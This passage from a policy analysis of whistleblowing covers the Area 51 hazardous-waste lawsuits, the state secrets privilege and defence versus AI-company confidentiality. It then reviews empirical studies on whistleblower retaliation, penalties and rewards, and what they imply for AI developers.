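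The plaintiffs sued under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the hazardous-waste law at issue at Rocky Flats, which lets private citizens bring cases. Helen Frost, Robert's widow, accused the Air Force of illegally storing, treating and disposing of waste. A second suit, known by the name of Kasza's widow, Stella, accused the EPA of failing to inspect the base and publish the results. The plaintiffs wanted to know which chemicals were involved so that doctors could treat them, and did not ask for damages.

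### The inspection and the president's exemption

EPA inspectors examined the base between December 1994 and March 1995, and the Air Force gave the agency an inventory of its hazardous waste. In May 1995 the two agencies signed an agreement for annual inspections, an inventory every two years and continued access for EPA staff. District Judge Pro wrote in *Doe v. Browner* that the agencies had done the inspection and inventory after the suit began and "no doubt because of it". This is unusually good evidence that insiders changed something, because Pro had read the classified reports and had no stake in the outcome.

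The waste law also required the EPA to publish its findings, but the Air Force had classified the inspection report. The EPA argued that the law could not require it to release classified information, since doing so was a felony. Pro disagreed, because Congress had made an exception for trade secrets but not for classified information. Instead, Congress let the president exempt a federal site if this was "in the paramount interest of the United States". Pro gave the government until 2 October 1995 to say whether it would declassify the reports or seek an exemption.

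President Clinton signed an exemption on 29 September. It covered only rules that would require disclosing classified information to unauthorised people. Each exemption lasts a year, and President George W. Bush renewed this one in 2002 and 2003. All other legal requirements still apply to the base (White House, 2003). Burning waste in a trench there was therefore still illegal, but the public could not check whether it had stopped.

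### The state secrets privilege

In Frost's case, the Air Force refused almost every request for evidence by claiming the state secrets privilege, the government's power to keep evidence out of court on the ground that disclosing it would harm national security. In the EPA case, the plaintiffs asked the government to admit or deny 76 statements. It admitted six, denied one and claimed the privilege for the other 69.

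The modern rules for the state secrets privilege come from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a Supreme Court case brought by the widows of three civilians killed in the crash of an Air Force bomber. The head of the department concerned must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. A judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. If there is, even the most compelling need for the evidence cannot overcome the privilege.

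A successful claim can affect a case in three ways, according to the appeals court's opinion by Rymer (1998), in *Kasza v. Browner*:

- The case continues without the secret evidence, and the plaintiff loses if she cannot prove her claim from other sources.
- The court rules for the defendant because the secret evidence would have supplied a valid defence.
- The court dismisses the case because its very subject is a state secret.

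The Air Force Secretary, Sheila Widnall, claimed the state secrets privilege for ten categories of information, including "security sensitive environmental data". She relied partly on the mosaic theory, which holds that individually harmless facts may reveal a secret when an analyst combines them. Frost replied that it was absurd to treat the existence of hazardous waste as a secret, and that the Air Force had effectively admitted the waste existed by making an inventory. The judges read Widnall's classified explanation in private and accepted it. They held that the subject of Frost's suit was itself a state secret, so she could not proceed even with her own evidence.

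Judge Wallace Tashima agreed that Frost had to lose but objected to part of the majority's reasoning. He thought the president's exemption should replace the privilege for information that the waste law requires agencies to disclose. The president must renew an exemption every year and report it to Congress, while a department head can claim the privilege without doing either. The majority answered that the privilege governs evidence in lawsuits and the exemption governs legal duties. That distinction is correct, but Tashima has the better argument, because the government was using both to keep the same facts secret and only the exemption made an elected official responsible.

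In November 1998 the Supreme Court declined to hear the Area 51 case (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *High court won’t review “state secrets” privilege in ‘Area 51’ case*, 1998).

### What the workers won and what they were denied

The workers won the inspection, the inventory and the agreement on future inspections. Pro also declared that the EPA had broken the law's disclosure rules. The workers' lawyer, Jonathan Turley, wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *Area 51* (2013) that they had shown that the government had violated federal law. He was right about the EPA's disclosure duties, but the courts in these suits did not rule on whether the burning was illegal.

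No criminal case settled the question either. Pro allowed federal investigators to interview the workers in 1996, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Area 51 interviews allowed* (1996), but the investigators had closed their file by the time of the 1998 appeal. Turley had said it was already too late to bring charges.

The government never told the workers what it had burned. Turley had hoped that the Pentagon would pay their medical bills or let military doctors treat them. Either would have helped without making the list of chemicals public, so secrecy alone does not explain why the government did neither.

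Frost also failed to recover her lawyers' fees. In *Kasza v. Whitman* (2003), the Ninth Circuit applied a recent Supreme Court ruling that plaintiffs qualify for fees only if they win a judgment or an enforceable settlement. An agency can therefore start obeying the law after someone sues, have the case dismissed and avoid paying the plaintiff's lawyers. That makes it harder for insiders to find a lawyer, even when their suit would make the agency comply.

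Judge Harlington Wood, who had joined the 1998 ruling without reservation, later urged the government to release any information that might help the workers. He suggested that the government could also settle, which would let the workers recover fees. A settlement could have given them more than years of litigation had.

Some workers became eligible for compensation in 2008 by a different route. The Department of Labor's *Expansion of Nevada Test Site to include Area 51* (2008) announced that the base had been part of the neighbouring nuclear test site from 1958 to 1999. This opened to them an existing programme that pays sick employees of Energy Department contractors $150,000 or more, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Health claim roadblocks end*. Eligibility depended on the employer, so of two men who breathed the same smoke, one could qualify and the other not. The programme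 covered Robert Frost's employer but not Dunham's, which the Labor Department classed as a Defense Department contractor even though Dunham had worn an Energy Department badge.

### State secrecy and commercial confidentiality compared

AI companies also restrict what employees may disclose, but mainly through contracts and trade-secret law. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

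| | Secrecy at a defence site | Confidentiality at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Criminal law, presidential orders on classification and a signed secrecy agreement | Employment contract and trade-secret law |
| Penalty for unlawful disclosure | Up to ten years in prison, and loss of security clearance | Usually dismissal or a suit for damages, though stealing trade secrets is a crime |
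| Who may lawfully be told | People with a clearance and an official need to know, including certain inspectors and legislators | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence, about a suspected violation of law |
| Whether a court can hear the evidence | Not if the government properly claims the state secrets privilege | Yes, usually under seal or with limits on who can see it |
| Who regulates | The EPA and state agencies for waste, through cleared staff | Mainly state attorneys general and the EU's AI Office; no US federal agency licenses models |
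| Who pays the fine | The public, unless the offender is a contractor | The company and its shareholders |

For accountability, the most important difference between defence secrecy and company confidentiality is probably how courts treat them. When a company says that evidence contains trade secrets, a judge can close the hearing or let only the other side's lawyers see the evidence, and then decide the case. Under the state secrets privilege, the court excludes the evidence and may dismiss the whole case. Even at Rocky Flats, grand jurors heard the evidence before a judge sealed it.

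The right to consult a lawyer differs almost as much between defence sites and AI companies. Workers at Groom Lake said the Air Force repeatedly threatened to prosecute them for contacting an attorney about their work, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Questioning of Area 51 workers delayed*. A court order sealed the office of their lawyer, Turley, because the government said it held classified documents, and he met his clients in motels and garages. Federal law specifically allows an AI company's employee to tell a lawyer a trade secret to report a crime.

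Commercial confidentiality can silence people effectively. Contracts may forbid criticism as well as the disclosure of secrets, as OpenAI's did for former employees until 2024. The threat of losing equity worth millions may deter a researcher more than a small chance of prosecution would. But a company can release someone from a contract, and public pressure can lead it to do so, whereas a defence contractor cannot release its employees from the government's secrecy rules.

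### Where cleared employees can report

People with security clearances can legally report wrongdoing if they choose the right recipient. Each large federal department has an inspector general, whose staff include people cleared to receive secrets. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. An urgent concern is a serious problem with an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress about such an activity, or retaliation for reporting a concern.

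The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible, and then sends it to the head of the agency. The agency head has seven days to pass it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. If the inspector general finds the complaint not credible or does not forward it accurately, the employee can go to the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head and follow instructions on how to contact the committees securely.

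The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 did not ban retaliation, despite its name. President Obama issued a ban in 2012, and Congress later wrote protections into law and extended them to contractors. Those rules also forbid managers to revoke a security clearance as punishment, since someone who loses a clearance usually loses the job and any chance of a similar one.

A separate law, section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code, protects employees of defence contractors who report gross waste, violations of law connected with a contract, or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. They can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the Justice Department, a court or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. The Defense Department's inspector general investigates complaints, and the employee can sue if the department denies a remedy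 or takes too long. The law creates no new right to disclose classified information, and it excludes much intelligence work.

These routes are better than nothing, but they keep the complaint within a small group. Inspectors general work inside the departments they investigate and cannot order repairs, and the president can dismiss most of them. A committee can hold closed hearings and cut funding, but its members may be unable to tell voters what they learned. A worker with a medical problem also needs a doctor, but an ordinary doctor is not an authorised recipient.

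### Telling the government a trade secret

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official in order to report a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in a court filing if it is filed under seal. The immunity covers employees, contractors and consultants, and applies to criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret law.

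Employers must mention the immunity in any contract that deals with confidential information. An employer that omits this notice can still sue an employee who discloses a secret, but cannot recover extra damages or lawyers' fees under the Act.

Suppose an AI researcher sends California's attorney general internal test results suggesting that the company has broken its published safety framework. Breaking the framework is illegal under the state's frontier AI law, so the researcher should have immunity even if the results contain trade secrets. The researcher would have no immunity for giving the results to a reporter or a private evaluator.

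The federal trade-secret immunity has two gaps. First, it protects people from liability but not from dismissal, so they also need a whistleblower law. Second, it applies only to reports of a suspected violation of law. California's frontier AI law protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger even when nobody has broken any rule, but the federal immunity may not cover a trade secret in that report. A company that sued such an employee might be retaliating unlawfully, but a researcher could reasonably be reluctant to report without knowing how a court would rule.

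### Why a government is a weak enforcer against itself

In the Groom Lake case, the EPA and the Air Force both answered to the president, and the Justice Department assigned one team of lawyers to defend them both. The plaintiffs objected that these lawyers might learn things from the Air Force that the EPA ought to investigate. The appeals court let the lawyers stay, partly because neither agency had complained, although agencies that shared lawyers were unlikely to complain about each other.

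An owner also wants its site to keep producing. The Energy Department wanted plutonium triggers from Rocky Flats, and the Air Force wanted aircraft from Groom Lake. A government that shuts down its own weapons plant loses weapons it wants, while the loss from shutting down a private plant falls on the company.

The president can also change the rules while a case is under way. In April 2026, during a suit over the Air Force's jet fighter training in Idaho, Oregon and Nevada, *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force's Jet Fighter Training Operations* (Trump, 2026) exempted the training from most water-pollution rules for a year. The order used the same "paramount interest" test as Clinton's Groom Lake exemption, but went much further. Clinton's exemption allowed the Air Force to withhold information about waste, while Trump's suspended the pollution rules themselves. AI companies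 cannot grant themselves such exemptions, though they can lobby for them.

Fines are another weakness, because a government that fines itself only moves public money around. For many years states could not fine the federal government, because under the doctrine of sovereign immunity nobody can sue it or make it pay without its consent. Ohio sought $250,000 in penalties from the Energy Department over pollution at its uranium plant in Fernald, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1992). The two sides settled the other issues by consent decree and left the fine to the courts. In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not consented to state fines for past violations of the hazardous-waste or water-pollution laws.

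### The Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992

Congress overturned the part of that ruling on hazardous waste less than six months later. President George H. W. Bush signed the Federal Facility Compliance Act on 6 October 1992. It made three main changes:

- States can fine federal agencies that break hazardous-waste law, even for a single violation.
- The EPA can issue enforcement orders against federal agencies in the same way as against private companies.
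- Federal employees can be personally guilty of crimes under the law, although their agencies cannot be.

The Act was not retroactive, so it did not allow fines for the burning that workers said had taken place at Groom Lake in the 1980s. Congress' *Public Law 102-386* (1992) also gave the Energy Department three years before it could be fined for unlawfully storing mixed radioactive waste of the kind held at Rocky Flats. After that, the department could still avoid fines if it followed an approved plan for treating the waste. The concession was reasonable because lawful disposal sites were lacking, but it gave the department extra time to solve a problem it had helped create.

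A state fine at least moves money out of the federal budget, and the U.S. Code's *Application of Federal, State, and local law to Federal facilities* generally requires states to spend it on environmental protection. Taxpayers still bear the cost, so the fine is a weak deterrent. The threat of prosecution may deter a site manager more, because the manager could go to prison.

The Federal Facility Compliance Act (FFCA) appears to have improved compliance. *Revisiting the October 1992 FFCA*, a page from FedCenter, an information service for federal environmental managers, says compliance was poor before 1992 and better afterwards. It credits the Act with the improvement, although the end of the Cold War also reduced the pressure to produce weapons.

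Still, the Act removed only one of the two obstacles that the Groom Lake plaintiffs faced. It was already in force when they sued, and Frost asked for civil penalties. But being able to seek fines against an agency is of little use to a plaintiff who cannot present any evidence that the agency broke the law.

### The case for secrecy

The Air Force had a serious reason to keep the chemicals secret. Its public statements do not explain exactly what it feared, but a foreign military might have learned from the ingredients of burned coatings how stealth aircraft avoid radar. A document released in an environmental lawsuit could then have led to pilots' deaths. The mosaic theory is also somewhat persuasive here, since a sheet-metal worker cannot know which detail an enemy analyst lacks.

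Pro and the three appeals judges all checked the claim and concluded that the government could withhold the information, though Tashima preferred to rely on the exemption. But they heard only the government's explanation, and the law required them to give it the "utmost deference". *Reynolds* shows the risk of that approach. When the government eventually declassified the accident report at issue in that case, it described failures in maintaining the bomber and contained little about the secret equipment on board.

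Secrets also lose value over time. A stealth aircraft crashed in Yugoslavia in 1999, and opposing forces recovered parts of it. Aftergood (2006) reported in *Groom Lake-Related Environmental Data Found Online* that a researcher had found an Air Force safety manual online listing the hazardous by-products of a burning stealth fighter. The manual was for emergency crews, and the Air Force had cleared it for release. By then the strongest reason for withholding similar information from the workers had probably gone, but the privilege does not expire.

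Secrecy can also make accidents more likely. In *The Lessons of Nuclear Secrecy at Rocky Flats*, Albright and O'Neill argue that officials ignored the lessons of a 1957 plutonium fire amid secrecy and pressure for production. A worse fire followed in 1969. An Air Force general later told Congress that if it had been a little bigger, it might have been impossible to contain. The Energy Department declassified important information about both fires in the 1990s, and Albright and O'Neill say this did not harm national security. But they were writing decades after the fires, and the same details might have been more useful to an enemy in 1957.

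Security therefore justifies withholding some information from the public for a time, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold it from the workers' doctors. The government could have given a few doctors clearances and the list of chemicals, just as it gave EPA inspectors access to the base.

### Where the two kinds of secrecy overlap

Some AI companies now work under both defence secrecy and commercial confidentiality. In June 2025 Anthropic announced models for use on classified government networks. The next month the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google and xAI, having already made a similar award to OpenAI. An employee with a clearance who finds a dangerous fault in a classified version of a model cannot simply report it to California's attorney general. The trade-secret immunity does not permit the disclosure of classified information.

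The state secrets privilege could also apply to lawsuits against an AI company that does classified work for the government. Only the government can claim the privilege, but it can do so in a suit between private parties, and courts have dismissed suits against the weapons maker General Dynamics on that ground. A researcher who sued an AI company for retaliation might lose if the facts concerned a classified project. The government would also be the company's customer, and officials who depend on a model may be reluctant to investigate it.

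Defence work might give other employees better protection, however. As worded, the law for defence contractors covers reports of a substantial danger to public safety even if the danger is unrelated to the contract. Unlike California's special protections, it is not limited to safety staff. An engineer at an AI company with a Pentagon contract might therefore be protected when reporting a dangerous commercial model to a member of Congress. But courts may require a closer connection to the contract, and the law may not apply to the flexible prototype agreements that the Pentagon often uses with technology companies.

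Information can be dangerous to publish even if no official has classified it. An easy way to make a model help with an attack is one example. Under the Atomic Energy Act, data on the design of nuclear weapons is automatically secret from the moment it exists, wherever it comes from, though it is unsettled how far the government can enforce this against private citizens. A safety tester who got a model to produce a workable nuclear weapon design might therefore hold information that most state officials cannot lawfully receive.

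Regulators can prepare for disclosures that involve secret material by getting security clearances for some staff before a report arrives. Nevada did this for Groom Lake, where state environmental officials with clearances could read the Air Force's inventory and the EPA's inspection report. An attorney general who receives reports about AI could do the same, and could tell employees in advance how to deliver sensitive material safely.

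## What studies of many cases show

Famous disclosures are a poor guide to how disclosure usually works, because few people record the ones that fail. Harry Markopolos's failed warnings about the Ponzi scheme run by the financier Bernie Madoff are a rare exception, and the public knows about them only because the fraud eventually collapsed. He gave the SEC everything he knew in May 2000 and kept trying for nine years. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) quotes him as later writing that nobody listened until it was far too late.

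News coverage can make disclosure look more effective than it is. Suppose 100 employees report hazards and ten of the reports lead to a penalty. If journalists cover eight of those ten and only two of the other 90, disclosure will appear to succeed 80% of the time instead of 10%. Researchers can reduce this error by starting from records that include unsuccessful reports, such as a regulator's full list of complaints.

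The better studies find that penalties are heavier in cases with a whistleblower, and that employees report more real violations when they have less to lose by speaking. None of them compares the outcome of a disclosure with the settlement the same company would have reached without it.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker took their 30 cases from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 data fields. Where information was missing, they gave a range. They put the rate of retaliation at 57 to 67 per cent because 17 of the 30 people definitely suffered it and another three may have.

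This method works reasonably well for describing what people do after finding wrongdoing. At least two-thirds of those studied first reported it within a year. Beri and Baker note that earlier research on less famous people also found a shift from internal to external reports. At least 40 per cent had doubted that anyone would act on their report. Such doubts may be even more common among people who stayed silent.

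Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample cannot show how often disclosure succeeds, because it contains only famous successes. Only 13 per cent of the people in it sought anonymity, probably because anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous. With 30 cases, the sample's rate of retaliation could differ from the true rate by some 17 percentage points through chance alone. The sample also includes Walter Tamosaitis of Hanford and John Barnett of Boeing, so it is not independent of those two case histories.

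Estimates of retaliation vary with the people studied. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines employees who had sued their employers under the False Claims Act and cites an older study of people who exposed corporate fraud. *The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) cites a survey of people who had reported misconduct at work, most of whom never became known to the public.

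| People studied | Share who suffered retaliation |
|---|---|
| People who reported misconduct, 2017 survey | 44 per cent |
| 30 notable whistleblowers | 57 to 67 per cent |
| Employees who brought qui tam suits | About 79 per cent |
| 17 employees who exposed corporate fraud | 82 per cent |

The rate is higher in the groups whose disputes went further. An employee whose manager listened and fixed the problem has little reason to sue, and reporters are unlikely to cover the case. People who sue also have a reason to describe their treatment as retaliation. The survey figure is therefore probably the closest to ordinary experience, though it counts milder harm such as ostracism as well as dismissal.

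### Penalties for financial misrepresentation

Call and colleagues carried out the most direct test of whether whistleblowers bring stricter penalties. They collected all 658 actions that the SEC and the Justice Department had brought since 2002 against companies for misrepresenting their finances. Of these, 148 involved a whistleblower.

Call and colleagues found most of the whistleblowers through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, OSHA has also handled complaints from employees who say their employer punished them for reporting financial misconduct, and it must pass the allegations to the SEC. They used a freedom of information request to get 934 of these allegations, filed between 2002 and 2010, then looked for enforcement actions against the same companies.

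ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017), from the university of one of the researchers, gives the predicted penalties.

| Predicted outcome | No whistleblower | Whistleblower |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for the company | $8.7 million | $30.5 million |
| Penalties for employees | $22.8 million | $69.4 million |
| Prison sentence | 22.5 months | 41.9 months |

Penalties were about three times as large in cases with a whistleblower, and prison sentences were almost twice as long. The likelihood of any penalty differed much less. Cases with a whistleblower were 8.5 per cent more likely to result in monetary sanctions on the company and 6.6 per cent more likely to result in criminal sanctions on employees.

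The dollar amounts are less certain than the direction of the effect. The researchers advised caution because a few enormous penalties can distort an average. A 2014 draft, summarised by JD Supra, used a larger set of actions and put the average increase in company penalties at $77 million, while the published figures imply about $22 million.

Regulators also began proceedings sooner when there was a whistleblower. But proceedings tended to last longer when the whistleblower came forward after an investigation had started, perhaps because investigators had more to check.

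Most of the whistleblowers came forward after regulators had begun investigating. Call and colleagues classed only 13 of the 148 cases as having a "tipster", someone who spoke up before the earliest known inquiry. Similarly, at Rocky Flats, Jacqueline Brever and other workers mainly strengthened a case that the FBI had already opened.

The true number of tipsters may be higher. For people found through OSHA, the researchers used the date of the retaliation complaint. If someone had warned the SEC a year before losing their job and complaining to OSHA, the researchers would have counted them as a latecomer.

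### Do graver cases attract whistleblowers?

Employees may be more willing to report the gravest frauds, which would draw heavy penalties even without a whistleblower. The researchers tried to account for this by controlling for factors that the SEC and the Justice Department say they consider when setting penalties, including the harm to innocent people, how many employees took part, whether they meant to deceive, how hard the offence was to detect and whether the company cooperated. They also controlled for the company's size, industry and enforcement history. Whistleblower cases still had heavier penalties than other cases that were similar in these respects.

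Statistical controls remove only the differences that researchers measured. Two frauds may look equally serious in the data even though one company's emails are far more damning, and the employees who read those emails may be the ones who speak up. This would make whistleblowers seem more effective than they are.

Other weaknesses of the study may instead lead it to understate what insiders contribute. An insider may be the reason prosecutors can prove that managers intended to deceive, or that many people took part. Controlling for intent and the number of participants then hides part of the insider's contribution. The comparison group may also contain whistleblowers whom the researchers couldn't identify, such as people who tipped off the SEC in confidence and kept their jobs. That would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

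The researchers could not tell whether the SEC or the Justice Department had used the information that came through OSHA. Someone who complained about retaliation at a company already under investigation counted as a whistleblower even if no prosecutor ever read the complaint.

The study also covers only cases that ended in enforcement, so its results do not reflect years of ignored warnings like Markopolos's. They show what tends to happen once a regulator has acted, but an employee deciding whether to speak also needs to know how likely the regulator is to act.

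A more convincing test would use an outside event that made people more willing to speak without changing how serious the wrongdoing was. Several later studies use such events.

### Cash rewards

Dey and colleagues studied more than 5,000 whistleblower suits filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. During those years, three appeals-court decisions increased what a whistleblower could expect to gain from suing. Each decision applied only in one part of the country, so the researchers could compare the change in suits there with the change elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. The method works well here because the judges, who were assigned to cases at random, were unlikely to have been responding to a local rise in fraud.

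The courts affected by the decisions received 6.9 per cent more suits. The Justice Department investigated them for 36.5 per cent longer on average and joined 3.2 per cent more of them, and 3 per cent more ended in a settlement. These figures are evidence against critics' prediction that rewards would bring a flood of worthless suits. Dey and colleagues also found no fall in the share of whistleblowers who had first reported the problem internally, although critics had warned that money would tempt employees to go straight to the government.

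Some of these results have other possible explanations. Investigations may have taken longer because the new suits contained better information, as the researchers think, or because officials had more suits to get through. The study also treats a settlement as a sign that a suit had merit, although companies sometimes settle weak claims to save legal costs. AECOM gave that reason for paying Tamosaitis. A rise in the share of suits that settle also does not show whether the terms were strict.

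The same study compared whistleblowers with colleagues of the same gender and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. Over the long term, the whistleblowers' income was about 8.6 per cent lower, or $6,500 a year. Their expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for more than 21 years.

This probably understates the financial cost of whistleblowing. The researchers could not see anyone's salary, so they used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. A whistleblower who lost half their pay but stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing. The $140,000 is also an average, and people whose suits fail receive no reward.

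Career records for a much smaller group, 89 people with profiles on a professional networking site, show that they found a new job within about a year on average, and that 52 per cent moved to one at least as good as the one they had left. But 35 per cent changed industry, which would be a serious loss for someone whose skills are valuable to only a few employers.

Beri and Baker recommend rewards for AI whistleblowers, citing a review of experiments in which money made people more likely to report. Only 27 per cent of the people in their own sample had a financial motive, but few had any prospect of a reward. The experiments give conflicting results on whether payment weakens people's moral reasons for reporting, which matters because at least 87 per cent of the sample appeared to have such reasons.

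### The fear of losing a job

*The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studies reports of physical hazards, using a large increase in unemployment benefits as the outside event. Higher benefits make dismissal less costly, so employees who fear it should be more willing to complain about an unsafe workplace.

When benefits rose, regulators received more safety complaints, found more violations and imposed more penalties. If the extra complaints had been baseless, regulators would not have found more violations. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor relations between managers and staff.

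An earlier draft, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9 per cent. The figure is a rough guess, because no law works perfectly and the estimate extrapolates from the effect of higher benefits to a situation that nobody has observed.

One weakness of the design is that governments often raise unemployment benefits when the economy is doing badly, which is also when companies short of money may neglect safety. But the draft reports that higher benefits did not themselves cause more violations. Retaliation is also an easier explanation than a weak economy for why the effect is strongest where employees have most to fear.

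*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, by Johnson, Schwab and Koval, looks at injuries, which matter more for safety than complaints or fines. Some US states made an exception to at-will employment, forbidding employers to fire workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Injuries fell substantially in those states.

Whistleblower protection may not explain all of the improvement. The exception also made it safer to claim compensation, so employers bore more of the cost of each injury and had a separate reason to prevent accidents. Still, this study is one of the few with evidence that legal protection leads to repairs as well as penalties.

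### Internal hotlines and later fines

Disclosures made inside a company may instead reduce penalties. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed almost two million reports to the hotlines of more than 1,000 US public companies. Companies that received more reports went on to have fewer lawsuits and government fines, and for smaller amounts.

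The published abstract does not give the size of the effect. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), in which the researchers describe an earlier version of the paper, gives figures only for lawsuits. They compared companies one standard deviation apart in hotline use, roughly the gap between an average company and a fairly heavy user. Over three years, the heavier users had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements.

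The researchers suggest that hotlines let managers fix problems before they become expensive. A less favourable explanation is that hotlines keep problems away from regulators. If so, companies with heavy hotline use should have fewer employees reporting to outside authorities. The earlier version found no evidence that hotline use increased outside reports and described no link between the two. That fits the researchers' explanation better, although outside reports may be too rare for a small effect to show up.

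The larger uncertainty is whether the hotlines caused the difference. A company with conscientious managers is likely to advertise its hotline, answer reports quickly and break fewer laws. In the earlier version of the study, companies with weaker governance used their hotlines less, so good management could explain both the reports and the low fines. The study has no outside event, such as a court decision or a change in benefits, that would separate the effect of the hotlines from the effect of good management.

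The data also came from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of these hotlines, and the researchers could not read the text of the reports. Most of the reports had little to do with physical danger.

| Subject of report | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, harassment and other personnel matters | 54.9 per cent |
| Business integrity, such as bribery or false records | 15.7 per cent |
| Misuse of company assets | 11.8 per cent |
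| Workplace safety | 8.1 per cent |
| Accounting and finance | 0.7 per cent |
| Unclassified | 8.7 per cent |

Even so, 8.1 per cent of two million is about 160,000 safety reports, so employees use general hotlines for hazards. The study does not show which of the changes at Millstone mattered most, but it supports the view that a low number of reports does not prove safety. The same caution applies to the internal channels that California now requires of large AI developers.

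### Press releases and workplace hazards

Employee complaints prompt more than half of OSHA's inspections, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025). Heese and Leonelli asked whether the agency could get more complaints by publicising its penalties. Their paper is a preliminary draft, but it follows the process further than most studies do, from the complaint to the inspection, the fine and the number of injuries.

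OSHA issued press releases for penalties above a certain amount and usually not for smaller ones. The researchers compared counties where a company's penalty led to a press release with counties in the same state where the penalty fell below the cut-off. Their data included over a million complaints, even those that produced no result, and 554 press releases issued between 2003 and mid-2023.

After a press release, complaints about other companies in the same industry and county rose by about 15 per cent. Inspections rose by 14 per cent, and violations and fines by 21 per cent. The researchers attribute about 460 complaints, 205 inspections and 914 violations to the 554 press releases.

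The increase in complaints appeared only when a news outlet covered the press release, and it was concentrated in states with strong unions, where employees have less reason to fear retaliation. It disappeared after about six months, so a regulator would have to keep publicising its cases to sustain it.

The evidence on injuries is weaker. Heese and Leonelli report that injury rates fell substantially over the following 18 months to two years and estimate that the press releases prevented 191 injuries. But their printed calculation uses an effect of 0.48 per cent, which would mean about two injuries prevented. A total of 191 requires 48 per cent, so one of the numbers must be wrong. Employers may also have improved safety because they read about a competitor's fine, whether or not anyone complained about them.

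### The comparison nobody has made

Researchers can properly test the simple model of bargaining only if they know what the two sides would have agreed to without the insider's evidence. None of these studies includes that information, and no published study appears to compare the outcome after a disclosure with the settlement the two sides would otherwise have reached.

| Study | What the researchers compared |
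|---|---|
| Call and colleagues | Penalties for different companies, with and without a whistleblower |
| Dey and colleagues | Suits and settlements before and after rewards increased |
| Heese and Pérez-Cavazos | Complaints and penalties before and after unemployment benefits rose |
| Stubben and Welch | Fines for companies with busy and quiet hotlines |
| Heese and Leonelli | Complaints and fines with and without a press release |

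Call and colleagues come closest to showing what a particular regulator would have accepted if no insider had spoken up, but they compare one company's penalty with another's. The studies with better designs measure whether more people come forward and whether regulators then find violations, so they do not answer that question either.

Agencies may have the records needed to test directly how insider disclosure affects settlement offers. Prosecutors and regulators often exchange several offers with a company, and an insider sometimes comes forward between offers. If agencies gave researchers the dates and amounts, the researchers could measure how much the offers changed after the insider came forward. The NRC could start with its mediated orders, if it recorded what each company first proposed.

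Even with good records, a single case could easily show a large change in the offer that had nothing to do with the insider, because prosecutors can disagree as widely as they did at Rocky Flats. Researchers would need many cases, including those in which an insider came forward and the offer stayed the same.

### From fraud to physical hazards and AI

Financial fraud is unusually easy to penalise because the law forbids misleading investors and courts can estimate how much they lost. An insider's documents can therefore increase the penalty by showing that the losses were larger or that managers knew about them.

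The OSHA studies suggest that part of this pattern holds for physical hazards, since extra complaints also led to more recorded violations and fines. But the fines were far smaller. Those that Heese and Leonelli attribute to the press releases totaled $2.21 million, or about $2,400 per violation. Even if a whistleblower's disclosure tripled a fine of that size, it would give a large company little reason to change.

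These studies also concern common dangers, which injure enough people each year for researchers to count. Nuclear accidents are too rare for that. Suppose an engineer's report leads a plant to make a repair that reduces the chance of a serious accident from one in 10,000 a year to one in 100,000. This great improvement would almost certainly not show up in the plant's injury record. The best available measures would be whether the operator made the repair and whether an independent expert thought it adequate.

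The evidence on penalties applies least well to AI companies, because many dangerous practices break no rule and California caps the penalty for breaking a safety framework at $1 million per violation. An insider can increase these penalties much less than penalties in fraud cases, where the predicted penalty for a company was $30.5 million when a whistleblower was involved.

The findings about fear and money are more likely to apply to AI companies, because they concern how employees respond to risk rather than what a regulator can punish. But the amounts would have to be much larger. The expected False Claims Act reward of $140,000 is about a quarter of the median annual pay that Anthropic engineers self-report, and unemployment benefits would replace very little of that pay. Beri and Baker therefore suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than the 10 to 30 per cent of penalties that the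 SEC offers, unless the penalties are very large. They also note that AI researchers work in a small, close-knit industry, which raises the social risk of speaking out.

There are too few frontier developers for a study like the one on hotlines, which needed more than 1,000 companies, so researchers will have to rely more on complete records of individual reports. California's annual summaries of AI employees' reports, required from January 2027, could provide the first such data. The summaries will be much more useful if they also include the number of reports that led to no action.
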